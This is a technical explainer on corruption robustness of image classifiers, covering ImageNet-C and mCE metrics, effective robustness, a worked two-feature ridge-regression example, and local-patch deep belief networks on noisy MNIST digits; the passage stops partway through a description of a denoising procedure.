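# Why neural classifiers trained on clean data fail on corrupted inputs, and how regularisation and pre-training change this

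## Clean training data, corrupted test data, and how the loss of accuracy is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label a photograph "frog" or "toaster", or a scanned digit as a number from 0 to 9. Neural networks are the standard classifiers for images, and they are accurate on new photographs that resemble their training photographs. Noise, fog or blur can lower their accuracy steeply, even on pictures that a person still recognises at once. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, that work out to about 76% accuracy on clean test photographs and about 39% on damaged copies of them.

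### What training optimises, and what a clean test set measures

A network computes its output from an input $x$ by way of adjustable numbers, its weights $w$. Training takes $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and searches for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w(x)$ is the network's output, a probability for each category. The loss $\ell$ is a penalty for poor answers, usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The training algorithm computes how the average loss changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

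Developers then measure accuracy on a test set of examples from the same source that were not used in training. If the training and test sets are both random draws from one distribution $p(x,y)$, test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on new draws from $p$. With 50,000 test images and an accuracy of 76%, the standard error is only about 0.2 percentage points.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) stress at the outset of *Accuracy on the Line* that this precision concerns only $p$. Every input in the sum above is drawn from $p$. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on those inputs have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that classifies foggy photographs better.

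A classifier's accuracies on $p$ and on a second distribution $p'$ can differ by no more than a distance between the two distributions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $p'$ give to any one event. This bound is nearly useless for corrupted images. Noisy photographs are so easy to tell from clean ones that the distance is close to its maximum of 1, and at 1 the bound allows any accuracy on $p'$.

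### Corruption as a change in the inputs

A corruption changes the input but not its correct label. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $p(y\mid x)$ is the distribution of labels for a given input. A corruption changes $p(x)$ and leaves $p(y\mid x)$ fixed. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) defines its corrupted test images in the same way.

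Treating the second factor as fixed is an idealisation. With enough blur, images of a husky and a wolf become indistinguishable, and no classifier, human or otherwise, could recover the label. Some of the accuracy lost under severe corruption is therefore due to missing information rather than a fault in the network.

An unmodelled corruption is one that a model's developers did not account for in either the training data or the model's design. Fog is unmodelled for a network trained only on clear photographs, but not once the developers add foggy photographs to the training set or build in a step that removes haze.

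Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average: the probability that the classifier still gives the right label after a corruption $c$, averaged over a set $C$ of corruptions,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim p}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big].$$

Adversarial robustness, by contrast, concerns the worst small change an attacker could design against a particular classifier. Nobody designs fog or sensor noise to fool a classifier, so average performance is the natural measure for them.

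Several techniques might raise that average. Regularisation is any penalty, constraint or change in training that restricts which solution the network learns. Weight decay, the most common form, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. This shrinks the weights towards zero, so a disturbance in the input tends to change the output less. Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are exactly zero. Engineers raise it by deleting connections from a trained network, or by training with few connections from the start. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored, cropped or noisy ones. In pre-training, the network first learns from other data or another task. Fine-tuning then continues training from those weights on the task of interest.

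### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Such techniques are usually compared on ImageNet-C, a set of damaged images created by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They applied 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The types cover noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather and daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital damage (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, ranging from barely visible damage to nearly unrecognisable images. That makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the damage varies from image to image, so no two photographs share a fog pattern. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so the "Gaussian noise" images, for example, also have slight compression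 damage.

ImageNet-C is for testing only, because a network trained on its 15 corruption types could score well without being robust to other corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training with other distortions, and supply four extra types (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for developers who need corrupted images to tune their settings. They also made a smaller companion dataset, CIFAR-10-C, which applies all 19 types at five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

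No list of corruptions can be complete. The survey *Larger is not Better* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes several successors to the original list, including a set of ten corruptions chosen to look as different from the original ones as possible.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would mostly reflect the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of network $f$ on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

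$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better.

A network can lower its mCE simply by being a better classifier everywhere. To isolate the damage done by the corruption, the relative corruption error first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

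$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}$$

The average over the 15 corruption types is the relative mCE. It is closely related to the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy in percentage points.

An invented example with two corruption types shows how much the two scores can differ. The entries are error rates in per cent, averaged over severities.

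| | Clean | Noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| New network | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The new network's corruption errors are 60/80 = 75% for noise and 40/60 = 67% for fog, which gives an mCE of about 71. The mCE is below 100 because the new network's error rate is 20 points lower on every kind of image, including clean ones, and not because the network is more robust. Noise raises each network's error rate by 40 points and fog raises it by 20, so the robustness gap is 30 points for both networks and the relative mCE is exactly 100.

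### From AlexNet to ResNet

Real networks of the 2010s behaved much like the invented pair. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of them, all trained on clean ImageNet images. They also list AlexNet's error for each corruption type. Multiplying that error by a network's corruption error for the same type gives the network's raw error, and averaging the raw errors across types gives its average corrupted error. Subtracting its clean error from that average gives its gap in percentage points.

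| Network | Clean error (%) | Average corrupted error (%) | Robustness gap (points) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 35.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 73.8 | 42.8 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 70.2 | 42.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 66.9 | 36.7 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61.0 | 37.1 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

Clean error fell by almost half from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and mCE fell by nearly a quarter, but the gap between clean and corrupted error grew by a point or two. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". On individual corruptions, though, ResNet-50 lost much less accuracy than AlexNet to changes of brightness (a relative corruption error of 62) and fog (79), but more to elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132).

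Even then, the stagnation did not hold for every network. In the same paper, ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with a clean error only one point lower, has a relative mCE of 88.6, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reaches 80.1. Scores have fallen a long way since. *DINOv3* (2025) lists 19.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better) for a large pre-trained network with 88.4% clean accuracy, although Li and colleagues caution that web-scraped training sets already contain most of the benchmark's corruptions.

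The comparison also depends on how the loss is measured. AlexNet, with 56.5% clean accuracy, has fewer correct answers to lose than ResNet-50, with 76.1%. Under corruption, AlexNet kept 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%. ResNet-50 is therefore considerably better by the share of accuracy kept, but no better by the number of percentage points lost. These figures alone are not enough to decide which measure is right, because they don't show how much corrupted accuracy to expect from a network with a given clean accuracy.

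### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, took that expectation from data. They plotted 78 standard ImageNet networks, each as a point with its accuracy on the usual test set on one axis and its accuracy on a shifted test set on the other. After a rescaling of both axes, the points fell close to a straight line. The rescaling is the logit, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ for an accuracy $a$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a gain of one point is harder to win. If $\beta(a)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for clean accuracy $a$, the effective robustness of a network $f$ is

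$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big).$$

A network on the line has $\rho = 0$. Its shifted accuracy is what its clean accuracy would lead one to expect.

A simple model from Miller and colleagues shows how the line can arise. Suppose two classes form round Gaussian clouds, and a linear classifier separates them with a boundary through the midpoint between their centres. Its accuracy is $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z$ is the distance from each centre to the boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. If the shift pulls the centres towards the midpoint, scaling the distance between them by $\alpha$, and widens the clouds by a factor $\gamma$, it multiplies $z$ by $\alpha/\gamma$ for every such classifier. When shifted accuracy is plotted against clean accuracy on axes scaled by $\Phi^{-1}$ (the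 probit, which behaves much like the logit), these classifiers therefore all lie on one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

With a slope of one half, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy falls to 84.1% on shifted data, one with 84.1% falls to 69.1%, and one that guesses at 50% stays at 50%. Their robustness gaps are 13.6, 15.0 and 0 points, but none is more robust than its clean accuracy predicts. A classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy would be 5.9 points above the line, which is its effective robustness.

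Accuracy on corrupted data means little without the clean accuracy beside it. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate under the shift but loses 14 points rather than 5. The gap alone can also mislead, since a classifier that labels every image "frog" has a gap of zero. Effective robustness can also make a model look better than it is. On a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues call this second comparison relative robustness, which is unrelated to relative mCE. They say a useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

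The line needs checking before anyone measures distances from it, because its position depends on which models define it and some corruptions produce no clear line. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) defines it using models trained from scratch, so that effective robustness captures what pre-training adds. For CIFAR-10 networks tested on fog, Miller and colleagues found that the line accounts for 99% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.990$), and changes in weight decay, training time or the amount of training data moved networks along it but not off it. For Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the images. Noise without those correlations disturbs directions in which clean images hardly vary, so two networks with the same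 clean accuracy can differ widely in how much accuracy they lose. In a linear model of that situation, weight decay did lift classifiers above the trend.

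## A two-feature classifier worked by hand

A classifier with only two input features can be solved exactly. One formula gives its errors on clean and noisy data, and shows which weight causes the loss of accuracy and how a penalty on the weights affects that loss.

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Feature A has mean $y$ and standard deviation 0.6, and feature B has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.04. Both are Gaussian and independent given the label. In a photograph, A might be the rough shape of an object, which is easy to see but varies between examples, and B a faint texture that hardly varies. B is fainter but predicts the label better, because its mean is 2.5 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.7 for A. A classifier that uses only the sign of B is wrong 0.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the sign of A.

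### The best rule on clean data

A linear rule computes a score $w\cdot x = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$ and answers with its sign. Let $\mu = (1,\ 0.1)$ be the mean of the features for label +1, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which here has the variances 0.36 and 0.0016 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For an example with label +1, the score is Gaussian with mean $w\cdot\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The rule errs when the score falls below zero. The case of label −1 is the mirror image, so the overall error is

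$$\mathrm{error}(w) = Q\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $z$. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes nothing, so only their ratio matters.

The best weights make the fraction as large as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$w\cdot\mu = (\Sigma^{1/2}w)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu) \;\le\; \sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}\,\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu},$$

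with equality when $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, give the same solution for any number of features, and no other rule, linear or not, has a lower error on two such Gaussian classes.

The weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu = (2.78,\ 62.5)$, and the error is $Q(3.00)$, or 0.13%. B's mean is 10 times smaller than A's, but its variance is 225 times smaller, so B gets 22.5 times the weight.

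### Equal noise on both features

We now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.2$ to each feature. The means don't change, and the covariance becomes $\Sigma + \sigma^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A's standard deviation rises only from 0.60 to 0.63, but B's rises from 0.04 to 0.20. The clean-optimal rule multiplies the noise in B by 62.5, so this noise typically shifts the score by 12.5, more than the score's mean of 9.0. The error rises from 0.13% to 24%.

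Using the new covariance in the same formula gives the best rule for the noisy data, $w = (\Sigma+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mu = (2.50,\ 2.40)$. Its error on that data is 4.9%.

Clean data alone can yield these weights too. Ridge regression fits the labels by squared error with weight decay, written here as a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. With unlimited clean data its solution is

$$(\Sigma + \mu\mu^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\mu \;\propto\; (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu.$$

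The term $\mu\mu^\top$ only rescales the weights, which does not change any prediction. A ridge penalty of strength $\lambda = \sigma^2 = 0.04$ therefore gives exactly the best rule under the noise.

The match is no accident. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, average the squared loss over the noise $\xi$ instead of generating noisy copies of the data. In the notation used here, the result is

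$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term disappears because the noise has mean zero. So for a linear model with squared loss, training on infinitely many noisy copies is the same as ridge regression on clean data, however strong the noise is. Any independent noise, Gaussian or not, gives the same result if it has mean zero and a variance that is equal for all features and does not depend on the data.

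The table gives the errors for several strengths of the penalty.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on B ÷ weight on A | Clean error (%) | Error with noise of 0.2 on both features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 0.13 | 24.1 |
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.04 | 0.96 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| without limit | 0.10 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Up to $\lambda=0.04$, the penalty lowers clean accuracy by 3.3 points and raises noisy accuracy by 19. Beyond that, it lowers both. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, $\lambda I$ dominates $\Sigma$ and the weights tend to the direction of $\mu$, so the rule ignores how reliable each feature is. The robustness gap still shrinks, from 1.5 points at $\lambda=0.04$ to 0.9, which is another reason not to judge a classifier by its gap alone.

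The penalty never helps on clean data in this example because the rule uses the exact means and variances, which a real classifier has to estimate. In simulations with 500 features and 500 training examples, Dobriban and Wager found that the unpenalised rule did poorly because inverting the estimated covariance matrix is unstable. A small positive $\lambda$ did quite well when the features were strongly correlated. So a penalty can improve clean accuracy by reducing estimation error, separately from any effect it has on noise at test time.

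### Noise on one feature

If the noise is instead added to feature A alone, with standard deviation 1, the ranking of the rules reverses. The clean-optimal rule now errs 1.4% of the time, the rule with $\lambda=0.04$ errs 17.4% of the time, and the limit of large $\lambda$ gives 19.3%. The clean-optimal rule multiplies the noise by 2.78, which is small compared with its mean score of 9.0. The penalised rule multiplies it by 2.50, but its mean score is only 2.7, because the penalty has removed most of the weight from B, the feature without added noise.

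The best rule for this noise has weights $(0.74,\ 62.5)$ and an error of 0.41%. It also corresponds to a penalty, but the penalty is now $1\cdot w_A^2 + 0\cdot w_B^2$. In general, zero-mean noise with covariance $C$ adds $w^\top C w$ to the squared loss. The ridge penalty is the case $C=\sigma^2 I$, where the noise is equal and independent on every feature. It protects against that noise but can do harm when the real noise is different.

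Other kinds of noise lead to other penalties. Van der Maaten and colleagues analyse noise that sets random features to zero, which penalises a weight more heavily when its feature typically has larger values. For impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) derives a penalty on sensitivity that is strongest at pixels that are already black or white and zero at mid-grey ones. Similarly, how well an image network trained on one kind of noise performs depends on the kind of noise in the test images.

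### Bishop's expansion for neural networks

A neural network is not linear in its inputs, so averaging its loss over noise does not give an exact ridge penalty. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed what it gives approximately. Let $f(x)$ be the network's output, and let the noise have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, with no correlation between inputs. Expanding $f(x+\xi)$ to second order in $\xi$ and averaging gives

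$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] \approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^{\!2}+(f(x)-y)\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right].$$

For $f(x)=w\cdot x$, the first derivatives are the weights and the second derivatives are zero, which gives the ridge penalty again. For a curved $f$, the last term can be negative, so it would make a poor penalty.

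Bishop shows that this term is negligible at the minimum. The function that minimises the noisy loss differs from the average label at each $x$ only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$. Averaged over labels, $f(x)-y$ is therefore also of order $\sigma^2$, and the whole term is of order $\sigma^4$. This leaves $\sigma^2$ times the average squared gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. Penalties on a function's derivatives are called Tikhonov regularisation. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same result in fewer steps. If the network fits its training points, then $f(x)\approx y$ there and the term vanishes.

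The derivation assumes small noise, a large training set and a network flexible enough to represent the average label at each $x$. Noise that makes a photograph hard to recognise is probably much too strong for it to apply. The result also concerns the training objective, and a small gradient at the training inputs does not guarantee a small gradient at severely corrupted test inputs.

Classifiers usually train on the logarithmic loss rather than squared error, and this changes the penalty. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied logistic regression, a linear score converted into a probability $p_i$ that example $i$ belongs to the first of two classes. Small Gaussian noise then adds approximately

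$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Training can therefore reduce this penalty either by shrinking the weights or by making the predictions more confident, whereas a plain ridge penalty falls only when the weights shrink. Wager and colleagues found that the approximation tends to underestimate the true penalty for very confident predictions.

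### When the best ridge penalty is negative

With noise on A alone, the best ridge penalty in the two-feature example is slightly negative. At $\lambda\approx-0.0012$ the weights have the ideal ratio and the error is 0.41%. A negative penalty rewards large weights, but *A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) shows that the problem still has a unique solution as long as $\lambda$ stays above minus the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix, the average of $xx^\top$. Here that limit is −0.0042.

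The weights shift towards B because the penalty enlarges the solution most in the weak direction, which is nearly that of feature B. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $m$, the penalty multiplies the unpenalised solution by $m/(m+\lambda)$. For $\lambda=-0.0012$, this factor is about 1.4 in the weak direction and 1.001 in the strong one. The same rule errs 29% of the time when noise of 0.2 is added to both features, so it does better on one corruption but worse on the other.

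Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, worked out the sign of the best penalty for ridge regression with many features when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If only the distribution of the features changes, the best penalty is never negative when there are more training examples than features, but it can be negative when there are more features than examples. In the second case, the fit already shrinks the solution at $\lambda=0$, and a negative penalty removes some of that shrinkage. This helps when the test inputs vary mostly along the directions that predict the target and the targets contain little noise.

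The first of these results does not rule out the negative penalty in the two-feature example, even though the training data is unlimited, because noise on A changes the relation between features and target as well as the distribution of the features. On clean data, a reading of 1 on feature A favours the label +1 by about 260 to 1. With the noise added, the same reading favours it by only about 4 to 1. The earlier idealisation that a corruption leaves $p(y\mid x)$ fixed therefore fails here. Patil and colleagues prove that when the relation between features and target changes, a negative penalty can be best even with more examples than features.

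They also find that the shift doesn't affect the best penalty if the true coefficients are random and equally spread over all directions. In that case, the best $\lambda$ is the number of features per training example divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, whatever the covariance of the test inputs. They doubt that real problems meet this condition. In a separate test, they used ridge regression to predict the value of each handwritten digit in MNIST. The best penalty was 1.03 on the full test set, 0.48 without the digit 4, 0.00 without 3 and 4, and −0.48 without 2, 3 and 4. Because the experiment removed digits rather than corrupting images, it supports the theory of shifts in general more than it supports any claim about corruption. In all these results, the best penalty depends on knowing the test distribution, which is unknown for an unmodelled corruption.

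### Features that predict the label

The clean-optimal rule relies on B because B predicts the label, and ignoring it would raise the clean error from 0.13% to 4.8%. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (Rajput, 2026) turns this observation into a lower bound on how sensitive a trained network must be.

The network in the theorem has an encoder, which converts the input into an internal representation, and a decoder, which converts the representation into the output. The target is $y = w_s\cdot s+\rho\,w_n\cdot n+\varepsilon$, where $s$ is the signal, $\varepsilon$ is random error, and $n$ is a nuisance, something that helps to predict the target in training but ought not to matter in use. All three are Gaussian. A predictor that ignores $n$ has an expected squared error at least $\rho^2$ above the minimum, so the best predictor must respond to $n$. If the decoder has Lipschitz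 constant $L$, so it magnifies any change in the representation by a factor of at most $L$, the encoder must respond to $n$ at a rate of at least $\rho/L$. Small input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ therefore moves the representation by a mean squared distance of at least the order of $\sigma^2\rho^2/L^2$, and more data or a larger network does not reduce this lower bound.

Rajput proves the bound only for this linear Gaussian model with squared loss, and reports that it is 100 to 1,000 times too low to be a useful estimate for a real image network. The bound also applies only if $n$ adds information about the target once $s$ is known. The $L$ in the denominator is another weakness, because an encoder can shrink its representation and the decoder can enlarge it again, which reduces the movement inside the network but leaves the output as sensitive as before. Whether a feature is a nuisance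 also depends on the conditions of use. Feature B is a liability when noise affects both features, but it is the most valuable input when noise affects only A.

The experiments in the same paper address corruption more directly. Rajput trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, on CIFAR-10. Rajput trained some versions on both clean images and noisy copies, with a penalty on the distance between the network's representations of each image and its copy. At each of four levels of test noise, accuracy was highest when the training noise had the same strength. With test noise of 0.20, the network trained at 0.05 got 46% right and the network trained at 0.20 got 69%. Their accuracies on clean images were almost identical, at 81.4% and 81.3%.

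The gain in noisy accuracy came from training on noisy copies, not from the added penalty. Rajput fitted a classifier to a deep layer of each network and tested it at a noise level of 0.10. Accuracy was 52.4% after ordinary training, 73.7% with noisy copies alone and 72.9% with noisy copies plus the penalty. These are single training runs, so the last two figures are effectively equal. This is consistent with Bishop's result that noisy copies already act much like a penalty on sensitivity. Adversarial training, which uses the worst small change to each image, gave the smallest drop between clean and noisy images, from 67.3% to 63.8%. But it was less accurate on both than training with noisy copies (78.7% and 73.7%), much like the rule with unlimited $\lambda$ in the table above.

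### What the linear example leaves out

With two features, any move away from the clean-optimal ratio lowers clean accuracy. The repetition in images can remove this trade-off. Suppose that feature B comes in 25 copies that are identical on clean data, as neighbouring pixels nearly are. A rule that puts a weight of 62.5 on one copy and a rule that puts 2.5 on each copy give the same answers on clean data, with an error of 0.13%. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to A and to every copy, the first rule errs 24% of the time and the second only 1.1%, because the noise in the copies largely averages out. The two rules have the same training loss on clean data, but even a very small ridge penalty favours the second, because spreading the weight makes the sum of squares 25 times smaller.

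A network also learns its own features, whereas the example takes A and B as given. Its sensitivity to a change in the input depends on the input, unlike that of a linear rule. Weight decay in a deep network shrinks each layer's weights, which only indirectly limits how much the output changes when the input does.

Many corruptions, unlike zero-mean noise, shift a feature's mean. Haze, for example, brightens a whole region. We can model this crudely by adding a constant 0.15 to feature B in every example. The clean-optimal rule then labels more than half of the −1 examples as +1, and its overall error is 27%. With $\lambda=0.04$ the error is 3.8%, because the rule gives B so little weight. A rule that also took the surrounding brightness as an input could subtract the haze and keep the full benefit of B, but no choice of the two weights can do that.

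## Handwritten digits and a deep belief network with local connections

A handwritten-digit classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights and learns its own features, but some of its failures can still be traced to particular weights. Tang and Eliasmith (2010), in *Deep networks for robust visual recognition*, trained two networks on clean digits. Each first-layer unit had a weight for every pixel in the first network, but only for the pixels in a small patch in the second. Adding a white border to the test digits raised the first network's error from 1.03% to 66.14% and the second's from 1.19% to 2.46%.

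The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image shows a white digit on a black background and is 28 pixels high and 28 wide, so the input is 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Both networks are deep belief networks, a design that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2006, when networks with several layers were hard to train from random starting weights.

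### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A deep belief network is a stack of simpler models called restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units $v_i$, here the pixels, and a layer of hidden units $h_j$. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0), and grey pixels count as probabilities of being on. The machine assigns every combination of visible and hidden values an energy,

$$E(v,h) = -\sum_i b_i v_i - \sum_j c_j h_j - \sum_{i,j} v_i W_{ij} h_j,$$

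and a probability $p(v,h) = e^{-E(v,h)}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. A positive weight $W_{ij}$ makes it likelier that pixel $i$ and hidden unit $j$ are on together. "Restricted" means that there are no connections within a layer. Given the pixels, the hidden units are therefore independent, and each is on with probability

$$p(h_j=1\mid v) = \sigma\Big(c_j + \sum_i W_{ij} v_i\Big), \qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

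Training needs no labels. It adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable, using the rule

$$\Delta W_{ij} \;\propto\; \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{model}}.$$

The first average is how often pixel $i$ and unit $j$ are on together when the pixels come from training images. The second is how often this happens in images that the machine generates, and finding it exactly takes too much computation. The usual shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts from a training image, samples the hidden units and then the pixels, repeats this a few times, and uses the resulting reconstruction instead.

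A deep network is built by training one machine on the pixels, freezing its weights, and using its hidden activities as the data for a second machine, and so on upwards. This procedure never trains the layers together, so a further stage adjusts all of them jointly as a model of the digits. In the final, supervised stage, the stack becomes an ordinary classifier and training lowers its loss on the labels. Tang and Eliasmith gave both networks 30 passes through the training set in this stage.

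### One 7×7 patch per unit

In the dense network, each first-layer unit has 784 weights. In the local one, each unit has a randomly placed patch of 7×7 pixels, and its weights outside the patch stay at zero. The training rule changes only by a factor:

$$\Delta W_{ij} \;\propto\; \big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{recon}}\big)\,M_{ij},$$

where $M_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ lies in the patch of unit $j$ and 0 otherwise. With 500 units, this cuts the first layer from 392,000 weights to 24,500, a sixteenth. The higher layers remain fully connected. Unlike a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter all over the image, the local network has separate weights for each patch.

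Tang and Eliasmith tested the networks on clean digits and on three corruptions: a white border that does not touch the digit, a rectangle of random size and position that covers part of the image, and random pixels turned white. The table gives the error rates in per cent, including rates for a denoising step and for two networks trained on noisy digits.

| Network | Clean | Border | Block | Random |
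|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.03 | 66.14 | 33.78 | 79.83 |
| Local | 1.19 | 2.46 | 21.84 | 65.50 |
| Local, with denoising | 1.24 | 1.29 | 19.09 | 3.83 |
| Dense, trained on noisy digits | 1.68 | 1.95 | 8.72 | 8.01 |
| Local, trained on noisy digits | 1.61 | 1.77 | 8.39 | 6.64 |

Local connections alone shrink the robustness gap by 98% for borders, 37% for blocks and 18% for random noise. Guessing would give an error of about 90%, so neither network trained on clean data is much use under random noise without denoising.

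### Why the border is easy and random noise is not

The border does not cover any of the digit, so the dense network fails only because its first-layer units respond to irrelevant pixels. These responses can arise from the training rule. A pixel at the margin is black in nearly every training image, so $\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{data}}$ is nearly zero. Updates to its weights are therefore negative or close to zero, and they nearly vanish once the reconstructions also leave the pixel black. The supervised stage does not correct these weights, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $v_i$, which is 0 when the pixel is black. The margin weights keep whatever small values they had, which do no harm on clean digits.

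A border two pixels wide contains 208 pixels. Suppose a dense unit has a weight of −0.05 on each. Turning all these pixels white lowers the unit's input by 10.4, enough to cut its probability of being on from 99% to 0.3%. The same happens to every unit in the layer at once, so the higher layers receive a pattern unlike anything in training. A weight penalty in the supervised stage would push these weights towards zero, since nothing in the clean data opposes it, but the experiment did not test this.

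Each unit in the local network connects to a 7×7 patch, which fits into the image in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. A two-pixel border overlaps only 160 of these, so about two thirds of the units give exactly the same output as on the clean digit. In *Robust Visual Recognition Using Multilayer Generative Neural Networks*, Tang (2010) measured how much each hidden unit's activity changed when a block covered part of a digit, and found that more of the units changed only slightly in the local network.

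Random noise leaves almost no patch untouched. If it turned one pixel in ten white, the chance that all 49 pixels of a patch would stay unchanged is $0.9^{49}$, or 0.6%, so only about three of the 500 units would receive an untouched patch. The noise also only brightens pixels, so its average is not zero and it does not cancel out when a unit sums its inputs. A block falls between these cases because it leaves distant patches alone but can hide strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

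### Removing noise from the hidden layer

The denoising step tries to repair the first hidden layer before the rest of the network uses it. It relies on an extra restricted Boltzmann machine with 1,000 hidden units, which Tang and Eliasmith trained on the first-layer activities that clean digits produce. Up to a constant, this machine gives the log probability of any pattern of activities $h$ exactly:

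$$\log p^*(h) = \sum_j d_j h_j + \sum_k \log\Big(1+\exp\big(e_k+\sum_j h_j W'_{jk}\big)\Big),$$

where $W'$, $d$ and $e$ are its weights and biases. The procedure has four steps:

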